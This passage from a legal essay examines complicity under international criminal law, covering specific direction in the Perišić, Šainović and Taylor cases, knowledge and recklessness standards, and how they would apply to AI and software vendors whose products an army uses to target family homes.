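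The test depends on the fourfold increase in criminal attacks, not the tenfold increase in houses listed, because listing a house does not in itself kill anyone. Attacks rose less than listings because the air force ran short of aircraft. If the aircraft could strike only ten targets a day, the tool would add no attacks. Even then, the vendor's staff might be complicit, because the tool would have helped choose which families died.

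The prosecutor will also want to know how many of the 120 homes the tool proposed. Suppose its records show that it proposed 100, and informers named the other 20. The tool's link to the attacks on those 100 homes is plain. For the other 20, she would have to rely on the tool's contribution to the policy as a whole, perhaps by showing that it gave the analysts time to follow up the informers' tips.

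Now suppose a rival could have supplied a tool that prepares 60 targets a day, which is also more than the aircraft can strike. The vendor's apparent effect depends on what it is compared with:

| Without this vendor | Family homes bombed in 30 days | Difference from 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts go on working by hand | 30 | 90 |
| The rival's tool arrives after 21 days | 57 | 63 |
| The rival's tool arrives on the first day | 120 | 0 |

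The vendor's lawyers will argue for the last row. Under the case law, a zero in that row would not require an acquittal, because the prosecutor need not prove that the attacks depended on this vendor. The middle row is more realistic, since armies take time to buy and install software, and it shows a large effect even on the comparison the vendor prefers.

The tool's price and its share of the air force's budget hardly matter, because a cheap program can have a large effect. The vendor also cannot use the 1,080 lawful strikes of that month to offset the 120 unlawful ones, because the effect on the family homes is the same however many barracks the air force also hit.

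### The theory of neutral business assistance

A threshold this low covers much ordinary trade. Judge Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi of the ICC wrote in 2012 that supplying an armed group with food or utilities might be a substantial or even essential contribution to its crimes. She thought requiring a minimum level of contribution would not solve the problem of such "neutral" contributions.

Hajdin defines neutral business assistance as help that a company gives for profit, through its normal channels and without adapting the product to the customer's crimes. His standard example is a lawful sale of weapons at the market price. He argues that the size of a sale's effect cannot distinguish wrongful sales from acceptable ones, because bread may help an army more than bullets do. He therefore proposes that courts weigh the harm of the help against its social benefits, and call the effect "substantial"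 only when the harm is greater.

He applies this to four kinds of sale, assuming each time that the seller knows about the crimes:

- Weapons that the customer uses in the crimes are almost always wrongful to sell.
- Ordinary goods that make the customer more efficient at committing crimes may be justified, if their part in the crimes is minor or their benefits are large enough.
- Weapons that stay unused, or that nobody can link to a crime, call for the same weighing, because they still raise the risk.
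- Ordinary goods with no clear effect on the crimes are presumed acceptable, until the seller learns that they are making a significant difference.

The theory deals well with food and medicine. Under the tribunals' rules, a baker who knowingly feeds a murderous army seems to count as an accomplice, and Hajdin can explain why the baker should not. But the theory is a proposal for changing the law. Hajdin himself complains that courts have looked almost entirely at the harm.

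The theory would also be hard to apply. Hajdin's example of military support for the Saudi-led campaign in Yemen is an easy case, because he weighs more than 150,000 deaths against vague gains in security. In the worked example, the vendor would want credit for the 1,080 lawful strikes, and perhaps for every hospital that uses its other products. The theory does not settle which benefits count, or how many strikes on barracks would outweigh the killing of one family. Engineers deciding whether to renew a contract would have to guess how a judge might weigh the harms and benefits years later, and criminal law ought to give clearer warning.

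Another approach would be to exempt ordinary business altogether. Hajdin illustrates this with an example from the German scholar Thomas Weigend. An arms dealer who sells to a dictator at the regular price would be innocent, even if he knew that the dictator would use the weapons for crimes against humanity. If he charged extra because of an embargo, he would be guilty. Charging the regular price seems a poor reason to acquit him, since the harm to the victims would be the same in both cases.

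International judges have not accepted such an exemption. In Blagojević's appeal, they held that doing only his "routine duties" does not excuse a person who knowingly makes a substantial contribution to a crime. It would be strange to give a seller a defence that a soldier does not have. According to Just Security, the Taylor appeal judgment also covers neutral assistance. German courts have a special rule for neutral acts, which requires the helper to have acted in solidarity with the perpetrator. But according to Hajdin, they find solidarity where the helper knows that the perpetrator will use the support for a crime, so this rule does not protect a seller who knows that.

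American judges in civil cases have been more sympathetic to business, and have treated computers and loans as less closely connected to the crime than poison gas. Norman Farrell, a lawyer whom Hajdin quotes, objects that indirect help can do more for the perpetrator than direct help, and that a company could easily get around a rule requiring directness. For example, a firm could sell an army the parts of a targeting system instead of the finished system.

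## Must the help be directed at the crime itself?

An army that commits crimes usually also fights lawfully, and most of what a supplier sells to it is useful for both. In February 2013, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) held that help given from a distance counts as complicity only if the helper directed it at the crimes, not just at the war. Lawyers call this requirement specific direction. It would protect many companies that know about their customers' crimes. Other judges rejected it within a year, but lawyers still disagree about whether the rule was sensible.

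### A phrase from the Tadić appeal

The phrase "specifically directed" comes from the 1999 appeal judgment in the case of Duško Tadić. The judges wrote that an aider and abettor carries out acts "specifically directed to assist, encourage or ..." to a particular crime, and that this support has a substantial effect on it. They were explaining joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that makes people who share a criminal plan and contribute to it responsible for the resulting crimes, and used aiding and abetting as a contrast. Someone who shares the plan need only do things that "in some way" further it. For an aider, who may not share the plan at all, the judges described a closer link between the help and the crime.

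Later judges copied the sentence but rarely applied it. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Momčilo Perišić* (2013), the majority made the phrase a firm requirement and listed 14 appeal judgments, seven each from the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, that had repeated it or used nearly the same words. Judge Liu Daqun, who dissented, found only one earlier case in which judges had expressly applied it to the facts, that of Mitar Vasiljević, who had guarded seven Muslim men to stop them escaping.

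Other judgments weighed against requiring specific direction. In 2001 appeal judges endorsed a definition of aiding and abetting that did not mention direction. In 2007 they explained that finding that practical help had a substantial effect would often imply a finding of direction, so the requirement added little. In 2009, in the appeal of the Yugoslav army officers Mile Mrkšić and Veselin Šljivančanin, they wrote that specific direction was "not an essential ingredient" of aiding and abetting, and in 2012 they saw no good reason to depart from that.

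### The general who supplied the Bosnian Serb army

Momčilo Perišić became chief of the Yugoslav Army's general staff, its most senior post, in August 1993. In neighbouring Bosnia, the Bosnian Serb army was besieging Sarajevo, where it shelled and sniped at civilians for three years. In July 1995 it took the town of Srebrenica and murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys. Perišić's army supplied the Bosnian Serb army with rifles, machine guns, mortar shells, rockets, fuel and training, often without asking for payment. The Yugoslav Army also lent it officers and kept paying their salaries, through a personnel centre that Perišić had persuaded his government's Supreme Defence Council to create.

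In September 2011 the trial judges convicted Perišić, by two votes to one, of aiding and abetting crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica, and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The sentence also covered his conviction for failing to punish those who shelled Zagreb, which the appeal judges later reversed because he had lacked effective control over them. The trial judges found that the Bosnian Serb strategy was "inextricably linked to" crimes against civilians and that Perišić knew about such crimes from diplomatic cables, intelligence and the press. Relying on the 2009 remark, they did not consider whether he had directed the aid at the crimes.

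The appeal judges acquitted him on 28 February 2013 and ordered his immediate release. They first held that specific direction had been the law since Tadić. They wrote that the 2009 remark was a single sentence in a passage about the mental state, and that the only judgment it cited had upheld the requirement. They reasoned that judges who meant to abandon a settled rule would have said so and given reasons.

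The judges then explained why earlier judgments had seldom discussed the requirement that help be directed at the crime. Most people convicted of aiding and abetting had been close to the crimes, and when a man guards prisoners for their killers, a court doesn't need to ask separately what his help was for. The connection is less obvious with a remote helper, so a court must consider direction explicitly. Distance in time and distance in place both matter in deciding whether a helper was remote, and the judges left room for other factors. They considered Perišić remote because the two armies had separate commands and were based in different regions, and no evidence showed that he was present when the crimes were planned or committed. They added that a court could still convict a remote helper if the evidence showed direction.

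Finally, they examined the evidence themselves. If the Bosnian Serb army had existed solely to commit crimes, any aid to it would have been evidence of helping with those crimes. But they considered it "an army fighting a war", and some of its fighting was lawful. So they looked for signs that the Supreme Defence Council, or Perišić on his own initiative, had directed the aid at the crimes. The council's minutes were about budgets, salaries and supply requests. The weapons were of kinds that any army uses, and nobody had proved that the bullets and shells found at the crime scenes came from Yugoslavia. The officers on loan received the same pay and housing as before the loan.

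The scale of the aid and Perišić's knowledge of the crimes were circumstantial evidence against him. A court can convict on circumstantial evidence only if guilt is the sole reasonable inference, and the judges thought it equally reasonable to infer that he was helping the general war effort. According to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Momčilo Perišić* (2013), the judges also warned that commanders could not escape liability by subcontracting crimes to a force they controlled.

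Judge Liu would have upheld the convictions for aiding and abetting. He argued that judges had never applied specific direction rigorously, so requiring it now would raise the threshold for complicity and let people who knowingly facilitate the worst crimes evade responsibility. He pointed out that Perišić could grant or refuse requests for supplies and had repeatedly urged the council to continue the aid. "We cannot abandon Ratko and others," Perišić told the council in January 1994, referring to the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić. At the end of the war, Mladić wrote to thank the Yugoslav authorities for their invaluable help. The trial judges had concluded that his army could not have operated effectively without it. Given how large, important and prolonged the help had been, Liu doubted that an acquittal was justified even under the majority's own test.

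Only three of the five judges accepted the requirement, fewer than voted to acquit. Judge Arlette Ramaroson voted to acquit but wrote that specific direction was not an essential element of aiding and abetting and that the trial judges had made no legal error by leaving it out. Two of the three who accepted it, Judges Theodor Meron and Carmel Agius, added that without the tribunal's past case law they would have considered treating it as part of the mental state.

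### How other judges rejected the requirement

The ruling soon led to two more acquittals. On 30 May 2013, trial judges acquitted Jovica Stanišić, the former chief of Serbia's State Security Service, and Franko Simatović, one of its senior intelligence officers. According to *Why the ICTY's "Specifically Directed" Requirement Is Justified*, a post by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the judges accepted that the two men had assisted units that committed crimes but found no proof that they had directed the assistance at those crimes.

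In September 2013 the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to require that help be directed at the crime itself when they upheld Charles Taylor's conviction and 50-year sentence. International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Charles Ghankay Taylor* quotes their reasoning that liability depends on a substantial effect, "not … the particular manner in which such assistance is provided".

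The Taylor judges found no requirement of specific direction in the trials after the Second World War, the International Law Commission's draft code or the practice of states. They presumed that the Perišić judges had merely followed the precedents of their own tribunal, the ICTY, and had not meant to describe customary law. Heller's *The SCSL’s Incoherent — and Selective — Analysis of Custom* (Opinio Juris, 2013) calls this presumption unconvincing, because the ICTY could apply only rules that belonged to customary law beyond doubt.

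Heller agreed with the Taylor judges about the post-war trials but thought the rest of their reading was careless. He argued that they had in effect dropped "directly" from the draft code's phrase "directly and substantially". He also argued that they had played down national laws under which an accomplice must intend to facilitate the crime, a requirement he thinks has the same effect as specific direction. His point about the draft code is the weaker one because, as he noted, the UN General Assembly never adopted the code.

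The ICTY's appeal judges reversed their position on 23 January 2014, less than eleven months after Perišić's acquittal. The case concerned Nikola Šainović and three other senior Serbian officials, whom the tribunal had convicted over crimes against Kosovo Albanians. One of them, the corps commander Vladimir Lazarević, regularly inspected his troops in Kosovo, but the trial judges had not found that he was present when they committed their crimes. The prosecution and defence disagreed about whether that made him remote, so the appeal judges decided they had to settle whether the requirement existed at all.

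The judges reviewed the case law of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals and then customary law, where they paid particular attention to British military trials held after 1945. They concluded that the Perišić approach was "in direct and material conflict" with both, as quoted in *Specific direction*, a digest published by the IRMCT, the court that took over the tribunals' remaining work. Judge Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov dissented. The defendants gained nothing from the dispute over direction. The judges did reduce three of the four sentences, as Koh (2014) reports in *ICTY Appeals Chamber Upholds Convictions in Multi-Accused Kosovo Case*.

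The Perišić judges tried to make their tribunal's earlier judgments consistent with each other, while the Šainović judges also checked those judgments against customary law. The second method is better suited to finding out what customary law contains. Neither account of the precedents is wholly convincing. Many of the judgments did include the phrase "specifically directed", as the Perišić judges insisted, but it had determined the outcome in almost none of them.

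In January 2015 the appeal judges repeated the Šainović position in the case of Vujadin Popović and other Bosnian Serb officers convicted of crimes committed after the fall of Srebrenica. The officers had belonged to the army that Perišić supplied.

### The retrial of Stanišić and Simatović

In December 2015 the ICTY's appeal judges quashed the acquittals of Stanišić and Simatović and ordered a new trial. Simatović had invoked *lex mitior*, the principle that an accused person benefits if the law becomes more lenient after the alleged crime. The judges answered that "specific direction has never been part of the elements" of aiding and abetting under customary law, according to a comment beneath Opinio Juris' *Specific Direction Again* (2015). On that reasoning, there had been no lenient period for the defendants to rely on, although Perišić kept his acquittal.

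The retrial ran from 2017 to 2021. The IRMCT's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović* (2023) summarises the new trial judges' findings. The two men had organised training camps for a State Security combat unit and local Serb fighters. In April 1992 they authorised the deployment of about 50 of these fighters to the Bosnian town of Bosanski Šamac. The fighters helped take over the town and, with other Serb forces, committed crimes against its non-Serb residents. The trial judges convicted Stanišić and Simatović of aiding and abetting those crimes and sentenced each to 12 years.

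On appeal, Stanišić argued that he had been remote from the training, that the training had been remote from the crimes, and that the training and deployment could have been for lawful activities. Perišić had been acquitted on similar arguments, but the appeal judges dismissed Stanišić's on 31 May 2023.

The appeal judges also found that both men had shared the aim of forcibly removing non-Serbs from large areas of Croatia and Bosnia, which made them members of a joint criminal enterprise. Part of the evidence was that their service had paid a paramilitary group, the Serbian Volunteer Guard, around the time when 75 non-Serbs were murdered near Sanski Most in 1995. The trial judges had looked only for payments to men who took part in the killings. The appeal judges held that this was too narrow, because payments to the wider group could also further the common plan. According to IRMCT's *The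 Appeals Chamber dismisses Stanišić’s and Simatović’s appeals*, they raised both sentences to 15 years. The finding about payments would be hard to apply to an ordinary supplier, because it depended on the two men sharing a criminal aim.

### The case for specific direction

Heller strongly doubts that customary law ever contained the requirement, yet he defends it. He argues from the tribunals' mental standard, which requires only that an aider know that the help assists a crime. Many organisations commit some crimes while doing much that is lawful. Anyone who knows about the crimes therefore cannot safely give such an organisation any help that might assist those crimes, however hard they try to prevent it.

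Heller's example dates from 2013, when the British government was considering arming Syrian rebels and the CIA had reportedly helped with weapons shipments from other countries. Much of the rebels' fighting was lawful, but UN investigators and Human Rights Watch had documented rebel war crimes. Heller argued that without a specific direction requirement, British and American officials would be accomplices to any crimes the weapons facilitated, even if they had done everything possible to support only lawful operations.

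Heller also thinks that critics misunderstand the role of custom. Judges need a basis in customary law to convict, because a court may not punish people for conduct that was not criminal at the time. A rule that narrows liability does not do this, so in his view judges need only a good reason to adopt it. That addresses fairness to the accused, but not the separate objection that judges should apply the law as they find it.

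In Opinio Juris' *More Misdirection on Specific Direction*, Heller explained that the helper must direct the assistance towards the crime, but need not direct the crime itself. An engineer who tunes a system to find families' homes so that soldiers can bomb them directs her assistance at the crime, even if she gives no orders and never speaks to a soldier. Some critics had misunderstood this rule, and a *Guardian* article stated that prosecutors now had to prove that the accused had "specifically directed" atrocities. The Perišić judges had also kept knowledge as the required mental state, and Heller corrected Judge Frederik Harhoff, who believed that commanders now had to intend the crimes.

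### The replies to Heller

Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar commenting on Heller's first post, accepted that the law must separate culpable from innocent help but thought that specific direction could only do so arbitrarily. He argued that Bosnia was not like Syria because ethnic cleansing was "the whole point of the war" in Bosnia. Heller largely conceded, agreeing that the test works badly when an organisation's activities are mainly criminal, and repeated that he was not defending its application to Perišić.

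Jens Ohlin, another scholar in the same discussion, suspected that the judges had wanted a stricter mental state but were bound by precedents that required only knowledge, so they put something that sounds like a mental state into the definition of the conduct. He would rather require purpose for complicity and create a lesser offence, with a much lower sentence, for people who knowingly facilitate crimes. Heller also agreed with this proposal. The Rome Statute already requires purpose.

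A commenter on Heller's later post tested the rule against the Zyklon B case, in which a British military court convicted suppliers of poison gas to the SS. The camps used the gas to kill both insects and people. The commenter argued that if a lawful use is enough to show that the help was not directed at a crime, even a supplier who wanted the prisoners dead would go free. The Perišić judges had cited the case and noted evidence that the defendants arranged for SS units to be trained to kill people with the gas. That evidence explains why those suppliers would still be guilty, but it does not answer the objection for a supplier who arranged no training and kept delivering the gas after learning that it was being used to kill people.

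Another commenter objected that a rule covering only people who aim their help at crimes would cover almost nobody, because people who help an army usually want some political result and do not care whether crimes happen along the way. This is the most important objection for companies, since a company that wants only revenue would also fall outside the rule. The commenter suggested requiring helpers who know about the crimes to take all reasonable steps to prevent their assistance from being used in them. This would protect the careful official in Heller's Syrian example but not an indifferent one, and it seems a better answer to Heller's worry than the Perišić test, which did not require any precautions.

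### Does precedent decide such cases?

Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, and his colleagues used the dispute to measure how far judges follow precedent. In their largest experiment, 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States each had up to 55 minutes to decide an international criminal appeal and set a prison sentence. A computer logged which documents they read.

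The computer also randomly assigned each judge a precedent that was unfavourable, favourable or strongly favourable to the defendant. It randomly varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no legal relevance, and whether the case file mentioned a short, medium or long sentence that might anchor the judge's own.

The precedent had a barely detectable effect. Spamann and his colleagues estimated that it mattered less than the sentence anchor and the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics. Judges from common-law countries, where precedent has more formal authority, did not differ systematically from the others in how they used the documents or explained their decisions. In an earlier experiment with American federal judges, the precedent had no detectable effect, but the defendant's characteristics did. Law professors had predicted that the precedent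 would matter more.

These judges worked alone, quickly and in an unfamiliar field, while tribunal judges sit in panels and take months. Only about 100 judges saw each version of the precedent, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the results give a company's lawyers reason not to rely too heavily on a favourable precedent. Evidence that executives joked about the victims, for instance, might harm their defence more than such a precedent would help it.

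### What changes for a supplier

Suppose the air force from the earlier example buys a general-purpose AI model that the seller also supplies to banks and hospitals. The air force lawfully bombs barracks but also secretly bombs family homes. The seller's staff know about the secret bombings and know that the air force's analysts use the model to choose targets.

| What the staff do | If the law requires specific direction | If it does not |
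|---|---|---|
| Go on supplying the standard model for all targeting | Probably not guilty, because the help serves the general war effort | Can be guilty if the model has a substantial effect on the attacks on homes |
| Add a feature, at the air force's request, for finding fighters while they are with their families | Can be guilty, because the feature is evidence of direction | Can be guilty |
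| Supply the standard model to a separate squadron that does nothing but bomb family homes | Can be guilty, because all of the squadron's work is criminal | Can be guilty |
| Block the model from ranking homes, then learn that analysts have got round the block and carry on supplying it | Probably not guilty | Can be guilty, though the block may help to show what the staff knew and when |

The two rules lead to different results in the first and last rows. The first row matters most commercially, because a company that sells a standard product has rarely designed it to assist a crime. If the law does not require specific direction, the staff's defence has to rest on what they knew or on how much difference the model made.

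Even under the Perišić rule, some AI suppliers might struggle to show that they were remote from the crime. The judges treated a long gap as a sign of remoteness, citing the Kupreškić case, in which the weapons were unloaded six months before the attack. A model running on the company's servers may answer an analyst's query minutes before a strike, and the company's engineers may be working beside the analyst. A court could infer direction more readily from the engineers' presence than from an automatic answer that no employee sees.

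No international court now applies specific direction as part of customary law, and the last acquittal by one for lack of it appears to be the 2013 trial judgment in Stanišić and Simatović. National courts need not follow the tribunals, so a supplier's lawyers could still cite Perišić there, but they would have to explain why a judge should prefer it to the same tribunal's later rulings. At the ICC, they would have a stronger argument based on the Rome Statute's phrase "for the purpose of facilitating".

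## Is it enough to know that the help will be used for crimes?

Under customary international law, a supplier who knows that her help will assist a crime can be an accomplice even if she doesn't want the crime to happen. The judges who acquitted Perišić kept this standard, and so did the judges who later rejected the specific direction requirement. The Rome Statute refers to purpose, so it may require more than knowledge.

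IRMCT's *Aiding and abetting* quotes the version of the test that appeal judges gave in Šainović in 2014 and repeated in Stanišić and Simatović in 2023. The accomplice must know that her acts assist the principal's specific crime and be aware of the crime's essential elements, including the principal's intent. In the example of the software firm, the sales manager who has seen Saturday's list of targets knows that the software helps the unit choose houses and that the officers mean to kill the families inside. It is no defence that she is interested only in her commission. Just Security likewise summarises the Taylor appeal as requiring the prosecutor to prove that the accused was aware of the consequences of his conduct, not that he desired them.

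Disapproving of the bombing would not protect the developer from liability either. The judges who tried Tihomir Blaškić thought that an accomplice must know the effect of his help and also intend to help, or at least accept that he might be helping. In 2004 the appeal judges removed the second requirement, ruling that knowledge is enough.

An accomplice's knowledge also limits what she is guilty of. In the 2005 appeal of Miroslav Kvočka and others over crimes at the Omarska camp, the judges held that someone who knows only that he is helping one person commit one crime is liable for that crime alone. If the sales manager knows that the unit bombs families but not that it tortures prisoners, she is not an accomplice to the torture, even if the same licence helped with both.

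### How precise the knowledge must be

A supplier seldom knows in advance exactly which crime a customer will commit. The trial judges in Furundžija held in 1998 that an accomplice need not know this. He is guilty if he realises that at least one of several crimes "will probably be committed" and one of them is then committed. Appeal judges adopted this rule in Blaškić, and judges at the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals have repeated it many times since.

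The rule allows for uncertainty about which crime will follow. Because of the word "probably", it also seems to allow for some doubt about whether any crime will follow. This is a lower standard than the near certainty about consequences that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires. The Šainović judges also said that a person who helps by failing to act must have known that the crime was probable. The rulings do not put a number on "probable", but it ordinarily means more likely than not.

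The judges use "specific crime" to mean a type of crime, such as murder, rape or torture. They wrote in Šainović that an accomplice need not know every detail, and that how much she must know depends on the scale of the crimes and the kind of help. The sales manager doesn't need to know an address or a victim's name. But a vague sense that terrible things happen in war would probably not be enough, because she would not be aware of the elements of any particular crime.

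For some crimes, an accomplice must also know about the scale. Extermination, for example, means killing on a mass scale. In the 2004 appeal of Elizaphan Ntakirutimana, a Rwandan pastor, and his son Gérard, the judges said that a person who gives one killer a weapon, knowing that he will use it to take part in a mass killing, can be an accomplice to extermination even if the weapon itself kills only a few people. The staff of a firm that equips one squadron could also be accomplices to extermination if they know that the squadron is part of a larger campaign of extermination.

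If courts read the Furundžija rule too literally, it would cover almost any large arms or software vendor. Suppose a firm sells the same system to 200 armies and police forces, and its staff believe that each has a 2% chance of using it in an atrocity this year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one will is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. The staff are therefore aware that somebody will probably commit a crime with their product. But the tribunals' test concerns the crime of a particular principal, and the probability for each customer is only 2%. On the better reading, the staff lack the required knowledge until they learn something that makes a particular customer's crimes probable.

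### How judges infer knowledge

Few defendants admit what they knew, so judges usually have to infer it from the circumstances. The trial judges who convicted Charles Taylor explained how they did this in the Special Court for Sierra Leone's *Judgement Summary* (dated 2011 but read out in April 2012).

Taylor testified that before he became president of Liberia in August 1997, he had not followed whether the rebels in Sierra Leone were committing crimes. The judges found that he had been much closer to the rebels than he admitted. He had advised their leader on what to do with hostages and money from an attack on Sierra Rutile.

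For the period after he took office, the judges relied on several kinds of evidence:

- Reports in 1997 by UN agencies and ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, described killings, rapes, amputations and looting.
- Taylor received a daily briefing from his national security adviser that covered press and intelligence reports. He also sat on an ECOWAS committee on Sierra Leone, so the judges inferred that he had read its reports.
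- ECOWAS imposed an embargo on arms and fuel in August 1997, and the UN Security Council imposed one on arms in October. The judges took the embargoes to show that governments recognised that military support could facilitate the crimes.
- In July 1998 Taylor himself condemned the "horrendous atrocities" in Sierra Leone. At his trial he accepted that by April 1998 anyone supporting the rebels "would be supporting a group engaged in a campaign of atrocities".

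The judges concluded that Taylor had known of the crimes since August 1997. That alone did not prove he knew his support would assist further crimes, because a customer that has committed crimes may stop. But the judges also found that he knew of the rebels' "propensity to commit crimes" and kept supporting them, and from this they inferred that he knew the support would assist further crimes. The inference was strong because the rebels, who called one of their operations "Operation No Living Thing", used terror as part of their strategy.

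Taylor's continued dealing with the rebels meant that he gave much of his help after he knew about their crimes, although it did not in itself prove that he knew. The same reasoning applies to an AI provider whose staff keep the service running after they learn of a customer's crimes.

Public reports are weaker evidence against a software engineer than against a president, who is briefed on them daily. A prosecutor would have to show that the reports reached the engineer, perhaps through a forwarded article or the minutes of a meeting. This is easier to show for an executive who answered a campaign group's warning letter, because her reply shows that she received it. But the executive must also know that her company's product helps an army murder civilians. A report of the murders may not mention the product, and the connection is much less obvious for cloud storage than for ammunition.

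In Stanišić and Simatović, the appeal judges added that a defendant's high rank, together with crimes committed openly and notoriously, can be enough to infer knowledge. This reasoning suits a security chief better than the head of a technology company. The head of a company with thousands of customers may have little idea what any one of them does, while the account manager may know far more.

Evidence of good conduct does not rule out a finding that someone knew their help would be used for crimes. Dominique Ntawukulilyayo, a Rwandan official, told Tutsi refugees to move to Kabuye hill and then brought soldiers there, who joined in killing them. He had helped other Tutsis before, during and after the genocide. In 2011 the appeal judges accepted that this help was relevant, but upheld the finding that he had known the refugees on the hill would die. They also noted a letter, written about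 a month after the killings, that recorded his request for soldiers to help find "enemies" among refugees. A company's ethics charter might therefore carry little weight against evidence about a particular contract, and messages that staff send after a strike could show what they knew before it.

Coco warns that deep-learning systems are often hard to explain, which makes it harder to prove in court what their users foresaw. This difficulty matters most when the system does something nobody expected, and less when officers deliberately bomb families, because the main question about the supplier is then what she knew about the officers.

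### Knowledge of genocidal intent

Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, commanded the Drina Corps during the Srebrenica massacre. The trial judges convicted him as a principal in genocide. In 2004 the appeal judges found that the evidence proved only that he knew some members of the army's main staff intended genocide, and that he did nothing to stop them using his corps's men and equipment. This was enough to convict him of aiding and abetting genocide, but it did not prove that he shared their intent. They reduced his sentence from 46 years to 35. Judge Shahabuddeen, in his *Partial Dissenting Opinion*, agreed with the trial judges that Krstić was a principal.

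The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges adopted the same rule later that year: an aider must know that the principal intends to destroy the group but need not share that intent. The Krstić judges left open whether kinds of complicity in genocide broader than aiding and abetting might require the accomplice to share that intent.

Persecution, which also requires a special intent, may be the more likely charge against a surveillance company. The accomplice must know that the principal intends to discriminate. But in the 2015 appeal of Vujadin Popović and others, the judges held that the help need not contribute to the discriminatory aspect of the crime. A face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone can therefore assist persecution, and the developer's staff could be guilty if they know that the police use it to round up a minority.

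In 2007 the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, held that a state is complicit in genocide only if its authorities at least knew of the perpetrator's genocidal intent when they helped. It found no conclusive proof that Serbia's authorities knew this when they aided the Bosnian Serbs who carried out the genocide at Srebrenica.

Whether a genocide is happening is often disputed when a company is deciding whether to sell. For example, a UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, and Israel rejects that finding. To be complicit, a sales manager must know that the people directing the killings intend to destroy the group, but she does not have to decide whether the killings legally count as genocide. If a general has told her of that intent, it should be no defense that she thought "genocide" was the wrong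 word.

If she knows only what newspaper readers know, the case against her is much weaker. Genocidal intent usually has to be inferred from speeches, orders and the pattern of killing, and well-informed people may disagree about what to infer. If she reads an accusation of genocide, she learns that somebody has drawn that inference, but not that it is correct. Her having read a detailed report that quotes the commanders' orders would be better evidence of her knowledge than her having read a headline, because the report would give her the facts behind the accusation.

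A court can try an accomplice without identifying the principal, and the Ngirabatware judges said in an extract quoted by Case Matrix Network that this rule extends to special-intent crimes, which include genocide. A company's lawyers therefore could not rule out complicity just because no court has convicted a general of genocide. A later finding of genocide would not prove what the sales manager knew when she renewed the licence.

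Prosecutors could argue, by analogy with the Furundžija rule, that a developer need only be aware that the customer *probably* intends genocide. That would stretch the rule, which concerns the likelihood that crimes will follow, while the rulings on genocide require the aider to know of the principal's intent. Prosecutors could more simply charge the developer with aiding murder as a war crime, which requires no knowledge of genocidal intent. Dutch judges convicted the chemicals trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide, partly because of doubts about whether he knew of such intent. A company that has satisfied itself that its customer is not committing genocide could therefore still be complicit in war crimes.

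### Does wilful blindness count as knowledge?

American law would treat the sales manager who refused to see the strike reports as knowing their contents if she believed it highly probable that the unit was bombing families and deliberately avoided finding out. The Supreme Court set out these two conditions in a 2011 patent case.

The international tribunals' usual definition of aiding and abetting does not mention wilful blindness. In 1998 the trial judges in the Yugoslavia tribunal's Čelebići prison-camp case wrote that a superior may not remain wilfully blind to his subordinates' crimes. But they were discussing command responsibility, for which it is enough that the superior had reason to know. The passage is weak authority for convicting a supplier, who has no command over her customer's soldiers.

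In practice this may make little difference. If the sales manager thinks the unit will probably bomb more families, she has the awareness that the Furundžija rule requires, and her refusal to read the reports is evidence of it. If she thinks the chance is one in five, her awareness falls short of that rule, but it would probably fall short of the American test too, since one in five is hardly a high probability.

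The difference could matter more in a genocide case, if judges require actual knowledge of the principal's intent, or at the ICC, whose statute defines knowledge as awareness. An international court could more safely convict her based on what she already believed than by treating the unread reports as though she had read them.

### Should recklessness be enough?

The knowledge standard gives companies a reason not to monitor how an army uses their models, because monitoring may produce evidence against their own staff. One proposed remedy is to make recklessness enough, at least for suppliers of dangerous technology. They would then be liable if they saw a serious risk that a customer would use the product in atrocities and supplied it anyway without good reason. The legal scholar James Stewart has argued more generally that an accomplice should face the same mental standard as the principal,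 so that recklessness would be enough for the accomplice wherever it is enough for the crime itself.

The Special Court for Sierra Leone has already moved some way toward a standard lower than knowledge. Taylor's trial judges said that an accomplice must know that his acts would assist a crime or be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that they would. Prosecutors defended this wording on appeal in a brief, included in Legal Tools' *Prosecutor v. Taylor*, which quotes the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's example of a person who gives a gun to "a well-known thug", knowing that he will use it or is reasonably likely to. The example is persuasive because a gun has few uses and the thug has a reputation. But the trial judges found that Taylor actually knew his support would assist crimes, so his conviction did not depend on the lower standard. A substantial likelihood is also more than a bare possibility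 that a customer will misuse a product.

The best argument for a recklessness standard is that the supplier can usually investigate before she sells, while the victims can do nothing. It also seems odd to punish an officer who recklessly attacks civilians, as customary law may, but not a vendor who took the same risk by supplying him.

The existing standard may already cover part of that gap. If recklessness is enough to make the officer guilty, his recklessness is one of the elements of the crime that an accomplice must be aware of. A vendor who knows the officers bomb houses without checking who is inside could meet the knowledge standard even if she doesn't know any particular house contains a family. This argument follows from the tribunals' wording, but applying it to an AI supplier would be new.

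The main objection to a recklessness standard is that it would turn ordinary trade into a crime. Consider a vendor with 200 customers that expects about four of them, or 2%, to use its system in atrocities this year. Under the knowledge standard, its staff are safe from prosecution until they learn more about a particular customer. Under a recklessness standard, every sale could expose them to prosecution if a court later decided that a 2% risk was too great. Firms that sell trucks, telephones or cloud storage to governments would have the same problem, and some might stop selling to entire countries, including their hospitals.

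Jouet writes in *Judging leaders who facilitate crimes by a foreign army* that, even under the existing standard, several ICTY judges seem to have feared "casting too wide a net" over leaders who give military aid. A recklessness standard would broaden liability further.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that recklessness covers only unjustified risks, so a firm that vets its customers, restricts risky uses and investigates complaints would have a good defence. But "unjustified" is a vague basis for a prison sentence, and it would leave engineers guessing, as would Hajdin's proposal to weigh a sale's harms against its benefits. Limiting the rule to dangerous technology would help more with purpose-built targeting systems than with general-purpose models, which are harmless in most customers' hands but dangerous in some.

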